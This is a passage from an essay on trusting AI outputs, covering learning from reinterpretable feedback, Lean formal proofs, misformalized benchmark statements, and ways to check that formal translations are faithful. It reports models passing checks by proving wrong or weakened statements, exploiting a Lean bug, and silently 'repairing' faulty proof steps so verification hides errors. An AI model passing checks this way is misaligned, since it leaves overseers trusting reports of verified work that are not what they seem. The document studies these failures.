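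Tanswell and Berg compare trust in a model's record to trust in the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to look for evidence that a given number is not prime. This comparison overstates how far a model's record can be trusted. For any odd number above 1 that is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices reveal this, so ten random choices will miss it less than once in a million times. The guarantee covers even numbers unlike any tested before, because the tester makes the random choices. A model's record carries no such guarantee, because no tester can draw at random from the cases a model will be given in the future.

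### Feedback that is open to reinterpretation

Community correction and testing both assume someone's judgement of a case is right. Abram Demski drops this assumption in *Learning Normativity* (2020), which asks how a system could learn norms such as the correct use of a language. Children learn to use a language correctly even though nobody can tell them all the rules and the people around them make mistakes. Demski concludes that a learning system should not fully trust any type of feedback. He also thinks nobody can define a perfect measure of success for either the behaviour or the way it is learned.

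Suppose caseworkers have marked 1,000 of a model's verdicts with take-home pay in mind. If training treats the marks as facts, the model will learn the misreading. Letting caseworkers express uncertainty won't help if they were confident. Demski therefore wants feedback to be reinterpretable. Once someone points out the definition, the system should be able to work out which reading the caseworkers used and discount their marks where the two readings lead to different verdicts.

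Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains why feedback must also apply to the reasoning process. People should be able to tell a system that a pattern of thinking is bad without showing that it led to a bad result. Ordinary process supervision can mark a misreading in one step as wrong even when the final verdict is right, but it treats that label as final. Demski wants people to be able to correct how the system interprets labels too, and he wants the system to generalise from those corrections, since people can't review every thought.

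Demski later called this goal complete feedback, in a post from his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*. Feedback is complete if the trainer can correct any part of the system, and partial if the trainer can correct only some parts, such as its outputs. Partial feedback always leaves some unwanted hypotheses that the trainer can't rule out. Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety in some sense but not sufficient, because the trainer still has to notice a bad hypothesis and object to it.

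It is not clear how to build such a system. If a designer adds a second system to judge the first one's reasoning, nobody corrects the second. Demski would prefer a single system that accepts feedback about all of its reasoning, including how it judges hypotheses. This is circular, because how much the system trusts a hypothesis can depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. In a comment under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he says it seems quite unclear how the system should update its beliefs on new information. His first attempt did not let the system reinterpret feedback, because each piece of feedback had a permanently fixed effect.

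In a 2021 review of the proposal, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman object that language has no single correct use for a system to learn, since norms differ between, for example, journalism and fiction. This matters less for the benefit, whose rule specifies which use of "income" is correct. Their other objection is harder to avoid. If a system judges its own way of learning, the outcome depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and nothing guarantees that two such systems will reach the same conclusions about norms. The number of corrections about how to read feedback is also finite, so two systems could accept them all and still differ on the next case, as plus and quus do.

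## Formal proofs that are correct but prove the wrong statement

Nobody can guarantee that a system will interpret a word as intended in a new case, but in mathematics a computer can check the reasoning with near certainty. People or models write statements and proofs in a formal language, and software called a proof assistant checks every inference. This is the strictest kind of step check, because a step that only looks plausible does not pass. The examples below use the proof assistant Lean and its library Mathlib, the largest collection of formal mathematics.

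### What Lean's kernel checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. People and models usually write the proof as a series of commands, such as "simplify" or "split into cases". Lean expands these commands into a proof term, a single expression that contains every inference. It then passes the term to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects the proof.

The kernel receives the proof term, the statement and the definitions they use. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, much as 5 is a term of the type "natural number". The kernel works out the type of the proof term and checks that this type matches the statement. A faulty term fails this check regardless of how the commands produced it.

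When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and whatever axioms the proof uses. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind hosts, many of them open research problems. A problem counts as solved only if the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rule prevents a model from declaring the conclusion as a new axiom and citing it. It also excludes "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept a statement without a proof.

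The guarantee applies only to proofs that reach the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success when no proof had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Kernels can have bugs too, and *Formal Conjectures* mentions an exploit of Lean's kernel that developers have since fixed.

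Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether the statement and its definitions say what their author meant. The misread benefit rule could look like this in Lean:

```
def income (gross tax : ℕ) : ℕ := gross - tax

theorem applicant_qualifies : income 34000 6500 < 30000
```

Lean can prove this theorem by calculation, because 27,500 is less than 30,000. The applicant still does not qualify, because the rule counts income before tax. The kernel cannot detect this error, because it has no access to the rule and does not interpret the name "income".

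### When 2 − 3 is 0

A Lean file can also go wrong when its author knows exactly what the original means. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number. If the ordinary result would be negative, Lean returns 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. This changes which statements are true:

| Statement about all natural numbers a and b | With ordinary subtraction | With Lean's natural numbers |
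|---|---|---|
| a − b + b = a | True | False, since 2 − 3 + 3 = 3 |
| If a − b = 0, then a = b | True | False, since 2 − 3 = 0 |
| a − b ≥ 0 | False, since 2 − 3 = −1 | True |

A model asked to prove a − b + b = a would fail however good it was at mathematics, while one asked to prove a − b ≥ 0 would succeed easily. Neither result would be evidence about the original problem. The author can avoid this by using integers instead of natural numbers or by adding the condition b ≤ a.

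Lean also returns a default value for some other operations that have no ordinary result. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of −1. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they mislead authors who have the ordinary operations in mind.

The type of a number also matters. In Lean, 1/2 × 2 is 1 with fractions but 0 with natural numbers, because 1/2 rounds down to 0. *Formal Conjectures* points out that if a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without fixing the type, a model could answer either 0 or 1 and prove it correct, because Lean would infer the type from the answer.

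Definitions can fail in the same way. A contributor to the collection defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. But a Lean polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any statement about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition applies the condition only to coefficients up to the degree.

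Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar fault in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. One problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence. In the Lean version, this became the assumption that no smaller natural number was a period. But 0 is a smaller natural number, and every sequence has period 0, because shifting it by 0 places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

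### Kinds of misformalization

A misformalization is a formal statement that Lean accepts but whose meaning differs from what the original was meant to express. *Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels by where the error arises. At the translation level, the original is accurate and explicit, but the formal version is wrong. At the underspecified level, the original is accurate but leaves something out. At the source level, the original does not express what was intended. The table gives the 291 cases that contributors have fixed.

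| Level | Type | Cases fixed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | Lean reads an expression differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | A Lean operation or object behaves unexpectedly, as subtraction does |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The formal version has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a stated condition |
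| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | The original omits a condition that experts take for granted |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | The statement changed as people repeated it, often through a typo |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The original contains a mathematical error |

Translation errors make up 87% of the errors that people noticed. Source errors may go undetected more often, because a reader has to know what the original author wanted to find them, whereas comparing the two texts is often enough to find a translation error.

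One reporting error concerns problem 918 in the list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It asks about a very large graph whose smaller subgraphs all have a limited chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to give neighbouring points different colours. In a 1968 paper, this number is at most the smallest infinity, but in a 1969 paper it is exactly the smallest infinity. The difference was noticed only when people and AlphaProof, a DeepMind proving system, found trivial solutions to the later version.

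An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their originals. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems and at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample left out open problems and included many simple test statements, so it may not show how common errors are among the research problems that attract the most attention.

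### Four problems from Erdős

Almost half of the statements in the DeepMind collection come from a website of Erdős's problems run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. AI systems have attempted many of these problems, and some of their proofs have exposed faults in the statements.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the Lean translation of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. Such an error can make a problem trivial. Suppose, as an invented example, that the task is to show that a sequence has infinitely many pairs m, n for which |x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/n, and that n is allowed to be 0. When n = 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0 and the right side is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. Every pair with n = 0 therefore satisfies the inequality, for any sequence.

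**Problem 707** is Erdős's question of whether every finite Sidon set can be extended to a finite perfect difference set. He offered $1,000 for the answer. In a Sidon set, no positive difference between members occurs twice. In a perfect difference set modulo v, the differences between members leave each nonzero remainder exactly once when divided by v. For example, {0, 1, 3} is a perfect difference set modulo 7 because its six differences leave the remainders 1 to 6.

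Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample to Erdős problem 707 in 2025, then learned that someone had already published one about 80 years earlier. They found this strange enough to want formal proofs of both. They knew no Lean, so they had ChatGPT write the proofs. The DeepMind collection already had a Lean statement of the problem, which should have protected them from proving the wrong theorem, but that statement was "incorrect for a subtle reason", as they wrote in a passage quoted in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 707* (2025), a record of a discussion among Lean users.

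Alexeev traced the fault to the case v = 0. Two integers are equal modulo 0 only if they are the same integer, so a perfect difference set modulo 0 is an infinite set of integers in which every nonzero integer occurs exactly once as a difference. One can extend any finite Sidon set to such a set by repeatedly finding the smallest positive difference d that is still missing and adding two numbers x and x + d that are far from all the others. The statement is therefore true if it allows v = 0, although the answer to Erdős's question is no. Alexeev called the fault minor, and requiring v to be positive easily repairs it, but a correct proof of the faulty statement would have supported the wrong answer.

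Problem 124 is harder to classify. In November 2025, Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a short Lean proof of it. In the Zulip Chat Archive discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone first needed to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom replied that the proof did settle a problem Erdős had asked, but that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which came from two 1997 problem collections. Its solution did not seem to address the harder version, which appeared in a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in the 1997 collections too and miswritten it.

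Later accounts disagree about what was wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization that made the problem weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only that the Lean statement had an unintended extra condition, which Aristotle's proof did not use. That condition did no harm, because the proof also works without it. If Bloom's guess is right, the real error is in the 1997 wording, and nobody could have found it by comparing the Lean statement with that wording.

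**Problem 728** is the one mathematical error in the table. The published version asks, in effect, whether for any positive ε and C there are natural numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both greater than εn,
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and
- a + b > n + C log n.

If ε is below 1, one can take a = b = n for a large n. Both products in the divisibility condition are then n! × n!, and 2n is greater than n + C log n. The corrected version restricts ε to small values and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ is any number greater than C. This rules out a = b = n, because 2n is far above n + C′ log n when n is large. The Lean version had faithfully copied the original, so a reader could notice the fault only by asking why anyone would pose such an easy problem.

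### Defects in benchmarks

Researchers compare proving models by the share of formal statements they can prove, so incorrectly formalized statements distort the scores. The best-known benchmark, miniF2F, has 488 problems from mathematics competitions and textbooks, each in an English and a formal version. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that could not be proved as written. Many others were easier to prove than the English version, for example because they gave away the answer or covered only non-negative numbers.

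The corrections lowered scores on some problems and raised them on others. In the test half of the benchmark, 45 statements had been much easier than the originals. The prover Goedel-V2 proved 42 of these before correction and 36 after. It also proved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been impossible to prove. Because simplified statements were more common than impossible ones, its overall test score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

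Ospanov and colleagues also tested complete systems, in which one model translated the English problem into Lean and another tried to prove the translated statement. On the original test problems, the best system scored 77.5% when every proof that Lean accepted counted, but 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems earned no credit, as in a real competition. The 28 percentage point difference is entirely due to valid proofs of the wrong statement.

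Other benchmarks have similar problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for common faults, such as a division with no condition that the divisor is nonzero. They ran these on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the programs could prove that the fault was real, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement.

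The larger figure includes duplicates, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems, and false alarms, where the condition reported as missing appears elsewhere in the statement. Just over half of the certified faults come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, where nearly all of them seem to involve axioms in the problem files.

ProverBench also includes a problem that was wrong before it was translated, so even an accurate translation would preserve the error. It gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 1, y = 4 is a solution, with u = 2, and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula swaps x and u, since u + x√3 is 2 + √3 for this solution.

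Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements with certified faults to see how much impossible problems matter. Two provers had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. The sample is small, but it shows that some failures on these benchmarks come from the statements rather than the provers.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

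The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up" in finite time. The official version lists four statements, A to D, and requires a proof of any one. According to A and B, a smooth solution always exists if no outside force acts on the fluid, while according to C and D, one can fail to exist when a smooth outside force is allowed.

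In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, with a written paper and a Lean proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean theorem is the statement of the problem from DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes such as notation. Because other people wrote that statement, it is less likely to have been altered to suit the proof. The result meets the official wording but doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

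Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct, but argue that it does not show the written proof is correct. They distinguish two kinds of autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. In the first, the model starts from a correctly translated theorem and uses the written proof as a guide to finding any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it translates the whole text, including each definition, lemma and argument, without changing its meaning.

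A model asked to translate a written proof into Lean can revise its version until Lean accepts it, but Lean doesn't compare that version with the original. If the written proof is wrong, the model can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by finding a different one. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this by asking GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

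They then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N differentiates φ in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean result needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves less than the paper claims.

This mismatch is not a sign that the paper is wrong. The paper's argument splits F into waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by up to |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|, according to an earlier bound in the paper. The product falls at least as fast as 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power above 2, so four extra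 derivatives are enough if the earlier bound holds. The Lean proof uses a fourth power, although a third would be enough. Its weaker lemma evidently suffices for the final theorem, since the kernel accepted the whole proof.

In the other example, the Lean proof differs from the paper in both the bound and the method. The paper bounds an integral involving pressure using only the size of the velocity difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The paper relies on a published theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact about the same operators. A mistake in how the paper applied the theorem would therefore not have affected the Lean proof.

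Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim to have found an error in it. Their examples support this. For instance, a reader who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 can't cite the Lean proof for the stronger bound. Confidence in the theorem itself depends only on Lean's kernel and on whether the formal statement matches the official one, not on peer review of the paper.

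They also argue more generally that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark looks trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such smallest number and r is undefined. A model could still write a version that Lean accepts, because a default value hides the problem, as it did with 2 − 3. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1.

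Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether there is an n for which a given equation has no solution. Checking one particular n can already be as hard as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. They also show that even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always decide whether such an n exists, and that more elaborate definitions make the task harder still.

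The theorem applies to a translator that must always respond with either a correct translation or a correct statement that none exists. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator would have to do so. Lean can also require a proof that n exists before accepting the definition. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must mistranslate any particular text, and it does not estimate how often models do so in practice.

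Bastounis and colleagues cite a Meta project as evidence of failure in practice. Meta said in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It said it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who looked for them could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check whether the translations kept their meaning.

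## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

Relying on other models, as Meta does, is one of several ways to test fidelity, the agreement in meaning between a formal statement and its original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows what such tests have to catch, using three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem. According to this theorem from calculus, a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum there. (On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.) In each version, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is continuous on K.

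| Version | Further condition | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is not empty | Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Correct translation |
| B | None | Same as A | False, because an empty K contains no x |
| C | K is not empty | For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true, because x can be y itself |

Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed. A failed proof attempt might raise suspicion about B, but not about C, which has a one-line proof. Comparing the wording would favor B, the closest literal match, because the English sentence doesn't include the condition that K is nonempty. A is correct because mathematicians take that condition for granted.

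In a pilot study of 400 translations by one autoformalizer, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of those in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. They do not name the system, so this rate is hard to compare with others.

### Judgement by two models

A simple test is to ask a language model whether the translation matches the original. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how well this works on 227 statements from four university textbooks, none of which came with a Lean version. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean code, and if OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

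All eight systems in the study produced some translations that compiled but failed this criterion. The gap between the share that compiled and the share that met the criterion was largest for an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library, ask another model for a draft and revise its work after error messages. It produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% had translations that also met the criterion. Three reviewers read all 67 rejected translations without knowing the models' grades. By majority vote, they confirmed 54 as mistranslations and judged the other 13 accurate.

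Lean's error messages account for much of the difference. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them met the criterion. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and 127 met the criterion. The number that compiled but did not meet the criterion therefore rose from 9 to 76. When a model keeps revising a statement until it compiles, it may remove part of the meaning while fixing the error.

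To test the criterion, the reviewers also scored 59 translations by Aristotle, the system that proved a version of Erdős problem 124. The criterion matched the majority's verdict on 54, or 91.5%. But most of the translations were accurate, and accepting every translation that compiled would have matched the majority on 53. The majority rejected only six translations that compiled, and the two models had approved two of those six.

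The results for the agent are better evidence that the models can spot mistranslations. An expert checked a sample of 70 from the 131 translations that both models had accepted and found 3 mistranslations. That suggests about six among all 131, compared with the 54 that the criterion caught.

As translators improve, a smaller share of the judges' rejections are justified. Suppose the judges reject 90% of mistranslations and 10% of accurate translations. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, the judges reject 270 wrong ones and 70 accurate ones, so 79% of the rejections are justified. If only 10 are wrong, the judges reject 9 wrong ones and 99 accurate ones, so 8% of the rejections are justified.

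Zhang and colleagues found signs of this with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the models' translations that compiled, but when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these, they classified only 4 as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, but Lean also proved that the two translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

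### Translation back into ordinary language

People who can't read Lean can still check a translation if a model turns it back into ordinary language. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for students in a linear algebra course. Students write a proof in their own words, and models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it. Another model then describes the Lean version in ordinary language without seeing the student's text, so it can't simply repeat what the student wrote.

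In 23 study sessions, students agreed with experts on 87% of the accurately translated steps and 83% of the mistranslated ones. The mistranslations they missed were usually in steps the system had marked as verified, and students paid more attention to steps with error messages. This is a serious weakness because a mistranslation does the most harm when Lean verifies it.

The translation back can also be wrong, as it was in four of the 40 mistranslated steps, or it can hide a difference. For example, "1/2" reads the same whether Lean treats it as a fraction or as natural-number division, which gives 0. Mohammad and Sheikh compared several methods on translations with planted errors, setting each method to flag about 3% of accurate translations. Back-translation caught 58.9% of the errors and a single model judge caught 63.3%. For errors in the type of a number or other object, the rates fell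 to 40% and 42%.

### Proofs of equivalence

If a trusted Lean version of a statement exists, Lean can help compare a new version with it. The basic test is to prove each version from the other, but any two theorems pass this test, even unrelated ones. For example, version A of the extreme value theorem follows from version C because a proof of A can ignore C and use the ordinary argument, and C follows from A in the same way.

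Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test called BEq, which also requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. They compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same textbook statements. BEq established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs, including 67 that were written differently. The other 70 remain unresolved, because a proof may exist even if the search didn't find one. Equivalence also doesn't show that either translation is correct. If both define income as pay after tax, Lean can prove them equivalent even if the original statement meant pay before tax.

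Mohammad and Sheikh's own method needs no trusted version. A model reads the English statement and writes probes, statements that should or should not follow from it. Lean then tests which probes follow from the translation. One of the English statements was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. Uniform continuity roughly means that, for any desired closeness of outputs, the same closeness of inputs is enough across the whole interval. The translation left out "closed". A probe about 1/x on the interval from 0 to 1, excluding the endpoints, exposed the omission because 1/x is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

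This method caught 89.6% of the planted errors. The paper's abstract reports 41.2% for checking only that a statement is well formed, but the results table lists that figure for attempts to prove the statement and 11.4% for the well-formedness check. The test may have favoured the method, because its probes target the same four kinds of error that were planted. On 384 translations written by a model, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.58 between a model judge and experts, and 0.81 between two experts.

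The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as correct if it is provably equivalent to versions that competent mathematicians would accept. By that definition, C is a correct translation of the extreme value theorem, because A and C are both theorems and so provably equivalent. The method may still distinguish them in practice, because it gives each proof attempt only 30 seconds and may fail to derive from C what it easily derives from A. But that result would depend on the prover being weak, and a stronger one could find the two versions equivalent.

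### Vacuous and refutable statements

Some faults are visible without any comparison with the original. A checker can try three things:

- *Prove the negation.* This catches version B, with the empty set as a counterexample.
- *Derive a contradiction from the conditions.* This catches the CombiBench problem whose conditions contradicted each other because every sequence has period 0.
- *Remove conditions and prove the statement again.* This catches version C, whose proof uses neither compactness nor continuity.

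A counterexample can show that a translation is wrong even when judges disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues used a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The original implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses. The agent's translation omitted this assumption, and Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

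A counterexample can take more work when the fault is inside one condition. Another statement gives two conditions for a function g to have a logarithm on a region. It must never be zero, and it must take every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version only required this of some loop, and a loop that stays at one point always qualifies. The translation therefore claimed that any function that is never zero has a logarithm. The function g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0 is a counterexample, but proving that in Lean requires some complex analysis.

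An accurate translation can be refuted because the original statement is false. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as false in the textbook or as missing context. A wrong translation can also pass all three tests. The theorem about the benefit applicant in the previous section uses the wrong kind of income, but it is true, its conditions are consistent, and none of them can be removed.

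### Lemmas that test a definition

Small test lemmas can catch that error. Before using a definition, its author can write down facts that should hold if the definition is right and have Lean check them. A test for the benefit rule could be:

```
example : income 34000 6500 = 34000 := rfl
```

The misread definition makes this income 27,500, so Lean rejects the test. Similarly, the faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients excluded every polynomial, so it would fail a test that checks whether 1 + x qualifies.

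The tests have to be chosen carefully, because one with no tax would pass on both readings of "income". Whoever writes the tests also has to know the right answer. If a model has read "income" as take-home pay and writes its own tests, it will probably expect 27,500 and the definition will pass.

General lemmas cover more than single cases. A lemma that income equals gross pay for every amount of tax would rule out the misreading, but it amounts to restating the correct definition. For more complicated concepts, authors can usually state some properties that a correct definition must have, but not enough to rule out every wrong one. As with quus, a wrong definition can agree with the correct one on everything the author thought to test.

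### Reading by an expert

The studies above measure other methods against experts, but experts also disagree and make mistakes. Pairs of reviewers agreed on Aristotle's translations 76% to 91% of the time. On a harder set of 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, they agreed only 70% to 75% of the time.

Some of the disagreement is about what a translation has to state. One translation stated that a map is injective (different inputs give different outputs) but not that it is a homomorphism (it preserves multiplication), because the map's type in Lean already guaranteed this. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. Both models had given it 10, so it is one of the two translations by Aristotle that the models accepted and most reviewers rejected.

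Other disagreements have a right answer. The review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged four translations that most of the human reviewers had called accurate, and Lean confirmed errors in two of them. One omitted the condition a ≤ b and was false without it. An expert in the mathematics can overlook such an omission, especially if the surrounding Lean code looks familiar. It is therefore safer to read a translation alongside attempts to refute it.

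### Fidelity one step at a time

To check a written proof or chain of thought with Lean, a model has to translate the steps as well as the statement they are meant to prove. Accurate translation matters most for incorrect steps, but models are especially likely to change those steps when translating them.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 small changes to mathematics problems and their proofs, then had seven models translate the changed versions. Suppose a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and then x = 7. If the researchers change the 14 to 16, an accurate translation should contain the false equation 2x = 16.

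Five of the models were general models or provers not built to translate proofs. When a number or symbol in the proof had changed, only 6.3% of their outputs that clearly contained either version kept the change, and the rest restored the original. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were built to translate proofs, kept the change in 41.8% and 26.1% of such outputs. One edited proof contained the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 2².

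All seven models followed changes to the theorem statement more often than changes to the proof. Gui and colleagues think that models tend to write whatever fits the statement and the rest of the proof. Their prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged the models to make repairs, so different instructions might give better results.

These repairs defeat the purpose of checking a proof, as GPT-6 Astra's correction of the faulty factorisation did. If the written step is 2x = 16 but Lean verifies 2x = 14, the error passes because the written step was never checked.

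The same problem occurred with real mistakes in the students' proofs from the LeanSide study. Experts found that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (18.8%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The matrices then had incompatible sizes, so the Lean version did not compile, and the model corrected the student's error when it revised the code. In many of the other mistranslations, the model turned a vague or trivial step into a stronger claim than the student had made.

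The error rate across these steps was only 3.5%, but the mistranslations were concentrated where accuracy matters most for an error-finding tool. Back-translation partly made up for this. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistakes by noticing that the system's description differed from what they had written.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, try to filter out mistranslated steps before Lean's verdict counts. Their system first splits each step into smaller inferences. Otherwise, if a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, Lean might prove that c follows from a even though the step to b is wrong. For inferences that look suspicious, a model writes a Lean version and another check scores its fidelity as

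√(P × C) × H.

P measures how well the translation keeps the premises, and C does the same for the conclusion. H is the average of five scores, which cover whether the translation

- expresses the same inference,
- keeps the same mathematical objects,
- keeps the direction of the inference,
- keeps premises as premises and conclusions as conclusions, and
- is a direct mathematical statement and not an empty or trivial one.

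Suppose a step derives ab > ac from a > 0 and b > c, and the translation leaves out a > 0. One of the two premises is missing, so P is 0.5. If C is 1 and H is 0.9, the score is 0.64. Without a > 0, Lean can refute the translation by setting a to −1, and the checker would report an error in a correct step. An added premise can let Lean verify a wrong step. Direction, role and the conclusion must also pass separately, so a translation that reverses an inference fails even if its other scores are good.

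On 350 olympiad-style proofs, the full system with GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first wrong step, or confirmed that there was none, in 81.4% of cases. This fell to 70.9% when Wang and colleagues disabled or loosened the fidelity check, and to 73.4% when they removed all Lean and arithmetic checks. Using unfiltered evidence from Lean therefore seems to have been slightly worse than using no evidence from Lean.

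The filter is far from reliable by itself. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and found that it had accepted 105 of 115 accurate ones, but also 13 of 20 inaccurate ones. Some of those 13 were trivial statements, and others had added premises or weakened conclusions. The system also used about 137 times as many tokens per proof as asking GPT-5.4 directly, which gave exactly the right verdict for 72.3% of the proofs.

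### What stands in for the intended meaning

Some methods compare the formal statement with a substitute for the intended meaning, and others use no substitute. The table applies each method to the definition of income as pay after tax.

| Method | Substitute for the intended meaning | When the wrong definition passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | Each model's reading of the original | Both read "income" as take-home pay |
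| Back-translation | The reader's understanding of the original | The reader makes the same mistake, or the back-translation just uses the word "income" |
| Proof of equivalence | Another formal version | The other version has the same fault |
| Tests for vacuous or refutable statements | None | Whenever the resulting statement is true and not trivial |
| Test lemmas | The answers their author expects | The author expects 27,500, or tests only people who pay no tax |
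| Expert reading | The expert's understanding of the rule and of Lean | The expert does not know the definition or misreads the code |

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two judges each missed 10% of mistranslations, 1% would get past both if their errors were independent, but 10% would if they missed the same ones.

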